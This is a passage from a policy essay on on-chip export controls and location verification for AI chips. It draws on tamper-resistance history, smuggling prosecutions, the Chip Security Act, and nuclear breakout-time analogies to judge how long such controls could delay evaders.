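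Nuclear weapons have much stronger protection. In the early 1960s the United States had about 7,000 of them in allied countries, and President Kennedy ordered the military to bring them under firm control or remove them. The resulting locks need a secret code, and other mechanisms disable the weapon if a thief breaks in. Designers assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several bombs to get one that works, so they always give priority to destroying the code. They also rely on competing laboratories that try to break the devices, soldiers who guard them, and inspectors who arrive without notice. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn wrote that these measures had so far stopped rogue governments from stealing a weapon.

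Anderson and Kuhn concluded that military agencies had limited confidence in tamper-resistant devices left alone with a well-funded attacker. A senior official at one agency read a draft and agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that one can at most "impose cost and delay". The only packages Anderson and Kuhn knew of that were designed for that situation were sensors for verifying arms treaties. These needed massive construction, and their purpose was to reveal tampering.

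### When governments attacked a chip, or ordered one

According to documents that Edward Snowden released, the British signals agency GCHQ copied the keys of millions of SIM cards by breaking into the systems that the manufacturer Gemalto used to load them. This is the clearest example of a state attacking protected chips on a large scale, and GCHQ did it without opening the cards. Anderson adds that generating a unique response from each chip's physical irregularities would not have helped, because the agency would have taken the file of responses too. The strength of the finished cards made no difference to this attack, which is the kind of supply-chain compromise that worries Ansari.

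In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt messages while letting the FBI read them. Officials claimed that its tamper protection could withstand a very sophisticated and well-funded adversary. Soon after the launch, the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the chip's communication protocol that let users keep the encryption while shutting out the government. Anderson and Kuhn heard from a reliable source that at least one American chipmaker had also reverse-engineered the chip. That took more effort and mattered less, because users could already bypass the government's access without it.

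### Game consoles

A console is closer to an AI chip than a smartcard is. It has a large, fast processor, it sits in the owner's home, and many owners want to play games they have not paid for. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen (2019) said that people had modified every previous console to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had gone nearly six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating. Kotaku reports that people considered the PlayStation 4 "jailbroken" by 2016. Chen and Kotaku may both be right, since an owner can run unauthorised software on a console without being able to play pirated games.

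The Xbox One lasted much longer. It went on sale in November 2013, and nobody announced a break of its deepest protection until Markus Gaasedelen presented one at a conference in 2026. The abstract of that talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), attributes much of the console's resilience to expendable layers of protection. Defeating one version of the software did not let an attacker run later versions. The only exception was a small piece of code fixed in the chip, which Gaasedelen attacked.

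Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) describes the first public break of the Xbox One as a hardware-level one that Microsoft cannot fix with an update. It came more than 12 years after the console's release, affects only the original 2013 model, and requires difficult work on each console. If export controls built into AI chips lasted as long, the chips would be obsolete before anyone bypassed the controls.

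However, attackers may not have tried very hard. Tyson points out in *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* that most of the console's games are also available on the PC, in better quality. Pirates could copy those games on a PC instead, but a country under an export ban has no comparable substitute for a frontier AI chip.

### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

In 2025 researchers demonstrated two physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD processors. Cloud companies sell this protection as "confidential computing". The attacks are relevant to AI chips because the H100's attestation also depends on such an environment.

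*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on the forum of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, argues that Intel and AMD never promised that the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in their processors would resist someone with physical access, and that most companies using the processors knew this and kept them in trusted data centres. Better defences have long existed, but buyers would not give up more than a few percent of performance, or pay much more, to get them. An earlier version of Intel's technology had extra protection for memory, but Intel removed it because it slowed the processor down.

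The essay comes from an industry that builds on these processors and wants better ones, but its account of what they were meant to do matches one published before the 2025 results. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, wrote that commercial versions exclude physical attacks from the threats they protect against, so anyone with physical access could defeat both their secrecy and their reliability. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence of how long a processor would last if its makers had designed it to resist its owner. They do confirm that a regulator cannot use today's processors against their owners.

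More money might not solve the problem. An export rule that required the protection on every chip leaving the country could create the demand that cloud customers never did. But Bellemare notes that some smartphone processors are designed to resist physical attack, and researchers have successfully attacked those too. He expects a processor secure against an attacker with unlimited skill and money to take considerable time to develop, if one is possible at all.

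### How far this evidence applies to AI chips

All these dates record when somebody announced a break. Pirates reveal their success by selling cards, and academics publish theirs, but an intelligence service has good reason to stay silent. In March 2016 the FBI's director claimed that the bureau could not open a locked iPhone 5c without Apple's help. A Cambridge researcher had a working method by August, and the FBI eventually used a service from a forensics company, whose method became public only later. If a company can keep a break private to sell it, a state can do the same while preparing for a decisive break. The Xbox One's 12 years are therefore only an upper limit on how long it held.

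The attackers were also weaker than a top power, so a device's survival is weaker evidence than its failure. A chip that a student defeated for $300 would not stop a state, but a university group's five years of work on the IBM 4758 does not show that a national laboratory would also have failed. Some devices may be considered secure partly because few people had reason to attack them, as was the case with SIM cards before pay television made smartcards worth attacking.

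Most of the devices cost far less than an AI chip, so their makers could spend only a little on protecting each one. An AI chip that sells for $30,000 could carry hundreds of dollars' worth of defences. It is also much larger, which can make it more expensive to reverse-engineer. Anderson reports that reverse-engineering services in China charge about 30 cents for each logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. At the same rate, copying the design of a whole H100 would cost more than $5 billion, and probably more still because its circuits are much finer. But an attacker may need to understand only the part that enforces the control. If that part were a separate module with a million gates, reverse-engineering it would cost about $300,000, which a smuggling ring could pay.

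## Which evaders a breakable control stops, and which it does not

A smuggling ring that can afford to attack a chip will do so only if the attack pays better than its other options. It could sell chips without the control instead, or its customers could rent computing power abroad. A breakable control therefore stops evaders who have an easier option, but not those for whom breaking it is still the best choice.

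Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack the control's logic by altering firmware where secure boot is weak, rearranging their work so that monitoring software does not recognise it, or exploiting mistakes in how a chip checks its licence. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware, can in principle counter these attacks.

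Tier 2 is well-resourced non-state groups in countries that tolerate them. They can buy equipment that reads a chip's secrets from its power use, or that disturbs its voltage while it checks a licence. They can attack selected chips this way, but not on an industrial scale. Tier 3 is states with specialised laboratories. These states can open chips, probe and edit their circuits, or corrupt a supplier.

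For tiers 1 and 2, Ansari wants evasion to cost more than compliance. For tier 3, an attack should leave evidence that others can find by inspecting the chips, cutting some of them open, or noticing inconsistencies in a registry.

This standard is hard to apply to smugglers. A company that dislikes a reporting rule can obey it at a known cost, but a ring that sells to a banned country has no lawful way to make the sale, so an attack has to cost more than the ring's profit instead. Ansari also has no separate tier for lesser states, which may lack a chip laboratory but need not fear their own courts. The table therefore separates four kinds of evader and gives a rough size for each.

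| Evader | Aim | Chips | Skills | Tolerance for loss | Cheapest other route | Control that would change its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling ring | Profit on resale | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Paperwork and transport; can hire technicians | Can lose some chips; fears prison | Chips without controls | A licence that costs more to break than the markup, or early exposure |
| Firm avoiding rules | Lower costs or more computing power | Thousands to over 100,000 | Strong in software | Low, because it needs suppliers and customers | Renting abroad, or dividing up a training run | Sound firmware and a modest chance of discovery |
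| Lesser state | Military, intelligence or economic uses | Thousands to tens of thousands | Security services, but no advanced chip laboratory | Fears no court, but has few chips to spare | Smugglers, foreign data centres or a stronger ally | A high cost on every chip |
| Top power | Lasting economic or military advantage | Hundreds of thousands or more | Laboratories, spies and influence over suppliers | High, especially in a crisis | Legal imports, rented chips and its own chip industry | A high cost on every chip in ordinary times; perhaps nothing in a crisis |

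### Smugglers

CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for location checks, values them at $5 billion to $7 billion. According to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, that many chips would have provided about 10 percent of China's capacity for training AI and 6 percent of its capacity for running it. Higher estimates would raise those shares to 40 and 30 percent.

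Later estimates are larger. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of China's computing power, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). Researchers have to infer such totals from detected smuggling, a difficulty that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. If investigators have found 100,000 chips, the total is 200,000 when half of all smuggling stays hidden and a million when nine tenths does.

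Nvidia has played the problem down. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). By December 2026 he had conceded that some chips had reached China, according to headlines in CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The company still considers the amount unimportant, and told reporters that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026). That figure leaves out any diversion that investigators have missed.

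The prosecutions show how some of these rings worked. In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted three people for allegedly sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three more with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, Asianet Newsable reports. The Vanguard USA reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 to China, and that a broker pleaded guilty in New York in a $2.5 billion case. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

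Each case involved moving chips, or planning to move them, to a country where they were not allowed. Even a weak location check on the chips would probably have given investigators a lead in most of these cases, and perhaps in all, because chips that reached China could no longer have responded quickly from Malaysia or Singapore. A single inspection gives less protection, as the smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia showed.

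Location checks are harder in places close to China. Kellerman describes a test in which a start-up used an H100's response times to locate it to within 500 kilometres. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from China, but not for Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, or Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the nearest point. For a check run from Taiwan to rule out the mainland, the chip's response would have to arrive within about a millisecond.

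American investigators have already hidden location trackers in chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But they have to suspect a shipment before it leaves. A check built into every chip could also expose a buyer nobody suspected, as could an insider who reports the scheme for a reward.

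A location check supplies evidence but does not stop a smuggled chip from working. An operating licence could, if breaking it cost more than a smuggling ring could earn. Suppose a ring buys chips for $30,000 each and resells them for $45,000, so it can spend up to $15,000 a chip on an attack. The firmware attack from the earlier cost table would break even at about 335 chips, and the laboratory attack, with $50 million of research, at 5,000. The manual attack would lose money at any volume because it costs $35,000 or more per chip.

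Some smuggling rings are large enough to pay for the laboratory. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. At the same price per chip, the $2.5 billion case would have involved about 67,000 chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks by law. According to CSIS, Senator Cotton's original Chip Security Act covered chips in two export-control categories. Periodic check-ins with a server could have served as the required security mechanism, and exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

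The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism, and that periodic audits could be enough. Commerce would choose from about four options, including ping-based checks, which use response times. Rehman has no legal training and describes the post as not deeply researched, but the post quotes the committee's text directly. Its main criticism is that inspections should come at random or with very little notice, because an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand.

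In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

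By November 2026 the Senate had included the act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised wording that month and that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

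The act was still pending on 3 December 2026. The head of an advocacy group that supports such measures told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the proposals passing was as high as 65 percent (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

Nvidia has begun checking locations itself. On 30 November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for government audits. CafeF reports that the software collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, and signs them with a certificate Nvidia put in the chip at the factory. Nvidia and American officials can then compare the results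 with the data centre named on the export licence.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia also planned physical inspections. Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler might avoid it by buying through a shell company that claims to be in another business.

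### What silence means, and who bears the cost

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

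A chip cannot answer a location check if it is switched off, or if it is in a warehouse, a repair shop or a building without an outside connection. A smuggler can therefore avoid the check by keeping a stolen chip off the internet, which is far easier than faking its location.

A regulator might still use the silence to identify diverted chips, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, none of which answer. On an ordinary day, 5 percent of the honestly owned chips also do not answer, so the regulator sees nearly 6,000 silent chips, of which about one in six has been diverted. If only 2 percent of those silent but honestly owned chips are still silent after 90 days, about 1,100 silent chips remain, and more than nine in ten of them have been diverted.

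Waiting makes the evidence much better but also gives the ring 90 days. If it diverts 2,000 chips a month, about 6,000 will have left before inspectors arrive, which is still far fewer than the 24,000 that would be gone if the scheme took a year to discover. The regulator could act sooner by making licence renewals depend on a recent response, so that chips that hadn't responded would slow down, but honest owners with connection problems would lose computing power too.

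Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would make responsible companies spend time and money on unproven systems and false alarms but do little to disrupt smugglers, who would send the signals through other networks or disable them. Hoefer would rather have governments vet customers more carefully, supervise resellers and monitor cloud providers.

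The possibility of rerouting is a weak objection to a check that measures delay. Sending a signal through another network takes extra time, so it makes a chip appear farther from the landmark, never closer. Rerouting is a much stronger objection to locating chips by their internet addresses. According to The Vanguard USA, in October 2026 the security company Lava found 32 B300s at addresses that appeared to be in China, but warned that a proxy could have made chips elsewhere look as if they were there.

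An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could still fake a delay-based check. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by differences in their hardware instead of by stored keys. In small tests, they recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. These tests do not show whether the method would work for hundreds of thousands of chips, or whether someone could imitate a chip's fingerprint.

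Hoefer's concern about honest firms is harder to dismiss, although the checks themselves should be a small burden. The CAIS Action Fund replies that data-centre operators already record far more revealing information about their chips, including power use and temperature. Nvidia's wider use of its software also weakens Hoefer's claim that tracking cannot work at scale. The larger burden may be explaining why chips missed checks. If an inspector had to visit every owner whose chips missed one check, legitimate customers would have good reason to complain. Inspectors would bother far fewer of them if they investigated only when many chips missed checks for a long time.

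The methods Hoefer prefers would also work better with location checks. An official who supervises resellers needs to know which ones to investigate, and it would be a strong hint if 500 chips from the same reseller stopped responding at the same time.

### Firms avoiding rules

A firm that attacks its own chips has much more to lose than a shell company, because it needs Nvidia's supply and its customers' trust. Suppose a firm with 10,000 chips could gain $20 million by breaking their licences, and the firmware attack would cost about $5.5 million. If discovery would cost the firm $300 million in fines and lost business, a chance of discovery above about 5 percent would make the attack lose money on average. A control that is fairly easy to break could therefore still deter the firm, as long as there was a modest chance of somebody noticing.

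Some places impose reporting duties or other obligations on training runs that exceed a computation threshold. A firm can avoid these obligations without tampering with a chip, and may find that easier. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer disguises a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations as 58 separate runs of 10²² each, spread over several cloud companies so that none sees enough to report. A firm can also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that falls below the threshold.

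The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Chinese AI companies can avoid the export ban by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. These chips stay where the export papers say they are, so they pass every location check, and a stronger check would not help. Hoefer similarly notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for somebody with ties to China.

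A former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, allegedly helped send Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion to Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report cited by El Español. The allegation is still under investigation. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, according to Lau and colleagues, and the department added it to a trade blacklist in November 2026. With regular location checks, the agents could have learned within weeks whether the company's chips were still responding from its data centres. If they were, the agents would still have needed the company's customer records to learn who was using them.

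A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with renting directly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Both measures depend on knowing the customer. On-chip controls can help by confirming which chips a data centre has, but the cloud provider's records have to show who rents them.

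### Lesser states

A less capable state may have good spies and engineers but no laboratory that can alter the newest chips. Its skills place it in Ansari's second tier, with well-funded private groups. But its government can protect the people who carry out the attack, so the threat of prosecution deters them much less, and evidence of tampering matters only if other countries are willing to punish the state.

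Such a state has not yet needed to attack a chip. Russia has powerful intelligence services, but the chips in the Indian case allegedly reached it through an ordinary commercial intermediary. If those 8,000 chips had carried licences, the buyers would have needed someone to break the licensing. The laboratory attack in the cost table would have cost about $11,250 a chip, or $90 million in total. A government could pay that if it could find people able to do the work.

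A weaker state might instead buy help from a top power. The seller could hand over a stolen signing key or a firmware flaw, which the buyer could use to unlock all its chips almost at once. It could unlock the buyer's chips in its own laboratory and keep the method secret. Or it could sell the buyer time in its own data centres, without attacking the buyer's chips.

Selling a key or a flaw is risky because the manufacturer may notice the buyer using it, then replace the key or repair the firmware before the seller needs the break for itself. If each customer had a 10 percent chance of exposing the secret in a year, selling to five independent customers would create a 41 percent chance that at least one exposed it that year. A top power saving a break for a crisis would probably want to keep it to itself. One that already had plenty of working chips might be more willing to share it with an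 ally.

Unlocking chips as a service exposes less, but the seller has to do the work on every chip. Suppose the seller has already paid for its research, each chip takes $20,000 of labour and machine time, and one in ten is ruined. Working on 8,000 chips would cost about $184 million, including $24 million for the 800 ruined chips, and would leave 7,200 working. The buyer could avoid paying for its own laboratory but would still bear the cost per chip.

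Private companies could also sell breaks, much as a forensics company sold the FBI a way into a locked iPhone. A regulator should therefore expect a less capable state to obtain any cheap break that is on the market and works on every chip of a product, even if that state could not have found the flaw itself. The best protection is a design that keeps each chip expensive to break even after someone has found a method, because the state then gains little from other people's research.

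### Top powers

A top power can carry out every attack in Ansari's third tier, but it also has the most alternatives to attacking. China could buy some chips legally. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. China also has its own chipmakers, but the CAIS Action Fund puts Huawei's capacity at only 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with an estimated annual Chinese demand for 1.8 million Nvidia H20s.

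Smugglers have supplied much of the rest, so the state has not had to. Chinese authorities discourage companies from buying American AI chips but often ignore imports through unofficial channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. As long as smuggled chips arrive without controls, a Chinese laboratory has little reason to develop an attack on those controls. Licences would give it a reason to do so, and might also push the government to spend more on domestic chips.

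Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If all of those had carried licences, the cost formula implies that the Chinese side might have paid about $28 million for the firmware attack, or roughly $60 a chip, and $2.3 billion for the laboratory attack. The manual attack would have ruined half of the chips, leaving about 225,000 working, and would have cost about $16 billion, including the value of the ruined chips.

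China could afford any of these attacks. In ordinary times, its government and companies would compare the attack with renting chips abroad or making more at home. They would break the licences if it cost $60 a chip, but if it cost $70,000 for each chip that still worked afterwards, on top of the smugglers' price, the alternatives would look much better. A control that a top power can certainly break may therefore still reduce its supply of smuggled chips for years. In a crisis, the government might no longer care about the price, and its supply would then be limited by how many chips its technicians could unlock each week.

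Ansari's requirement for detectable evidence does little against a top power under an export ban. American inspectors cannot check the machines in a Chinese military data centre for signs of tampering. They might learn from a registry that 50,000 chips had stopped responding, but they would not know whether somebody had broken the licences or left the chips in storage. Even with proof, the United States would have fewer penalties to impose, because it already bans the sale of its best chips to China.

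## Breakout time: when delay is worth having

Even in a crisis, a top power's technicians can unlock only a limited number of AI chips a week. That delay helps other countries only if they notice the unlocking in time and can respond. Nuclear negotiators face a similar problem, and they use breakout time to judge how close a country is to a bomb. For chips, breakout time is the time from the first observable step of a violation to the forbidden result.

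### The one-year aim of the Iran deal

In April 2015, Iran and six world powers agreed on the outline of a deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* defines Iran's breakout timeline as the time it would need to acquire enough fissile material (uranium or plutonium) for one weapon. American officials put this at two to three months. The deal was meant to extend it to at least one year and keep it there for at least ten years.

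Bomb-grade uranium contains a much higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Iran raised that share in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. A country can break out sooner if it has more centrifuges, better ones, or a larger stock of partly enriched uranium, and the deal limited all three. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest type, and enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. It would also reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and limit its research on faster centrifuges. Inspectors would monitor the production of important centrifuge parts for 20 years.

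John Kerry, then US secretary of state, argued that a year would give the world plenty of time to react. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* doubts this, because American officials would first have to validate any sign of a violation. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, if Iran could ever produce the material faster than inspectors could detect the attempt, it would effectively have a nuclear weapons capability already.

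Breakout time covers only the time needed to obtain about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, and making a weapon would take longer. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry’s Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that Iran would gain little by stopping at one bomb's worth, because it would reveal its intentions before it had a weapon to deter an attack. Even material for two bombs would be enough only if the first test succeeded.

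The year of warning also depended on the deal surviving. The United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran in 2025, and the deal ended that October, according to the encyclopedia entry *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Earlier, while diplomats were trying to revive the deal, Misztal and Ruhe (2022) estimated in *Iran’s Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* that a new one would leave a breakout time of only 4.8 to 6.5 months, depending on which centrifuges Iran used.

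### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It calls this the conversion time. According to its 2001 safeguards glossary, inspectors should normally detect missing material in roughly the same time.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
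|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal and pure compounds, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time. Even where the two match, if inspectors only just meet the goal, governments have very little time to respond. They have only as long as the state needs to transport the material and assemble the bomb, which the IAEA leaves out of the conversion time. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times but defines detection time as an estimate of the time available for detection. Governments that need several months to act would have to subtract those months before making that estimate.

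Inspectors may also miss a violation altogether. The 2001 glossary gives two standard detection probabilities for checks of nuclear accounts, 90 percent and 20 percent. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states but acknowledges that nobody can really quantify the effect.

### The same calculation for chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with certain preparations, verifying AI treaties through chips would mostly raise problems that nuclear arms control has already solved. The basic calculation, at least, carries over easily. Delay protects when

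time to convert the chips + time to train or run the forbidden system > time to detect + time to respond

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips with on-chip controls and can free 500 of them a day. Freeing them all takes 200 days, and training the forbidden system takes another 90. If other countries need 240 days to detect the violation and respond, they finish 50 days before the state does. If a product-wide break instead frees all the chips in 5 days, the state needs only 95 days, and the other countries finish responding 145 days too late.

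A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would be very large, at about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, and this estimate assumes the same rate per chip.

However, adding the two periods overestimates the warning time, because the state can choose a faster plan. It could stop converting at 67,000 chips and train on those for longer. It could also start training as soon as it had freed the first chips and add the rest as they became available. The next table compares these plans, assuming that twice as many chips do twice as much work.

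| State's plan | Days until the system is ready | Days left after others respond |
|---|---|---|
| Free all 100,000 chips, then train | 290 | 50 |
| Free 67,000 chips, then train | 268 | 28 |
| Train on each chip as soon as it is free | 190 | None; the response is 50 days late |
| Use a product-wide break, then train | 95 | None; the response is 145 days late |

A training run that keeps changing size would probably lose some time, but the state could lose almost 50 days and still finish before anyone responded. The control would protect against this plan only if technicians could free no more than about 310 chips a day.

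The time to respond includes the time needed to confirm the violation and agree on what to do. The response must also work against chips the state has already freed, so refusing to renew their licences is not enough. The Iran deal prepared a response in advance. If Iran failed to fulfil its commitments, American and European sanctions would "snap back into place". Under an agreement to pause AI development, other countries could respond by restarting their own projects, and could do so much sooner if they had kept their staff and data centres ready.

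### Research before the clock starts

Breakout time begins with the first step that others can observe. A state could spend three years looking for a way to defeat the control, ruin 300 chips, and then keep the method until it was needed. If nobody saw the research, those three years would add nothing to the warning time. The 300 ruined chips would be only 0.3 percent of the state's stock, and the state could report them as ordinary failures.

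The state could also use those years to build machines and train technicians. If it could then free 2,000 chips a day, freeing all 100,000 would take 50 days instead of 200. Even if it waited until every chip was free to start AI training, it would finish in 140 days, well before the other countries could respond.

The IAEA has the same difficulty with nuclear bombs. So unless it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it assumes the state has already built the facilities it needs, tested its methods on dummy parts, and made the bomb's other components. The conversion time therefore covers only the work that remains after the state has taken the material.

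A cautious chip regulator would similarly assume that a state already had a working attack and a staffed workshop. The research cost *F* in the earlier formula would then add no warning time, however large it was, and only the work needed on each chip would cause delay. A design that takes years to defeat but seconds per chip to unlock afterwards would therefore be much less useful against a prepared state than one that needs long work on every chip.

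Physically modifying each chip can also require equipment that is hard to hide, though exploiting a firmware flaw would not. In the earlier off-switch example, altering one chip took about a week of machine time. At that rate, altering 500 chips a day would require about 3,500 machines, and other countries might notice a state buying or building that many. They could also monitor the makers of such machines, much as inspectors monitored the production of centrifuge parts under the Iran deal.

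Inspections could also let a regulator count some of the research time. The IAEA may accept slower detection in states where it has found no undeclared activity, and a chip treaty could do the same where inspectors were free to search for secret laboratories. If the state had to hand over the ruined chips, traces of tampering on them might also expose the research.

### A pause with two to three years of warning

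In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, a proposal for an AI pause took the Iran deal as its model. It would hold AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. It defines these as either full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, or the ability to carry out biological weapons attacks. The proposal would not set a permanent limit on capabilities or computing power.

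The proposal sets a longer breakout time than Iran's one year because AI systems speed up AI research. Going from 80 percent of the way to a dangerous system to 100 percent would take less time than going from 60 to 80, whereas each kilogram of enriched uranium takes about as much work as the last. The estimates are also very uncertain, so the proposal favors aiming for three years, which might yield only one, over aiming for one year, which might yield only four months.

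A government could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could lower the permitted level again. The proposal even suggests destroying the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of systems as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6.

By the proposal's estimates, the best models are about one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, and the best downloadable models are six to eight months behind them. Nobody can recall models that have already been downloaded, so even if developers destroyed everything more capable, an evader starting from those models would need only about 18 to 32 months to reach that point at the current pace. To guarantee three years in the worst case, chip limits would have to halve the pace of progress.

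Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that nobody can calculate AI breakout times well enough to schedule inspections by them. Inspectors can estimate a nuclear breakout time from a country's uranium and enrichment plants. But there is no mature science for predicting AI progress, new capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and researchers do not fully understand how training computation affects performance. They therefore favour on-chip controls that block forbidden work.

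This is a strong objection to predicting when a project will reach a given capability, but a weaker one to estimating how long technicians need to convert chips. In the first plan above, training took 90 of the 290 days. If a better method cut that to 30, the total would fall to 230 days and the response would be 10 days late. But if conversion took 400 days instead of 200, the response would still finish 190 days early despite the same improvement in training. A state might also break the controls that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse prefer, so other countries would still need to know how quickly it could use the freed chips.

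A treaty could avoid some of the forecasting by limiting the number of operations in a training run instead of the capability of the resulting model, but the limit would need regular revision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the same concern as Ansari about better algorithms and distributed training.

### How the warning time shrinks

Even a correct estimate becomes outdated as countries acquire more computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leading country and a follower both pause work on more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart before the follower catches up.

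At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. It would normally make about four fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. But under the model's assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up after a year, and 5.7 after two. If detection and response took 10 months, the leader would have enough time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

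Better chips shorten the conversion time in a similar way. If each new chip did twice the work of an old one, a state would need to free only 50,000 chips instead of 100,000. Freeing 500 a day would take 100 days, and training would take another 90. The state would finish in 190 days, before a 240-day response was complete.

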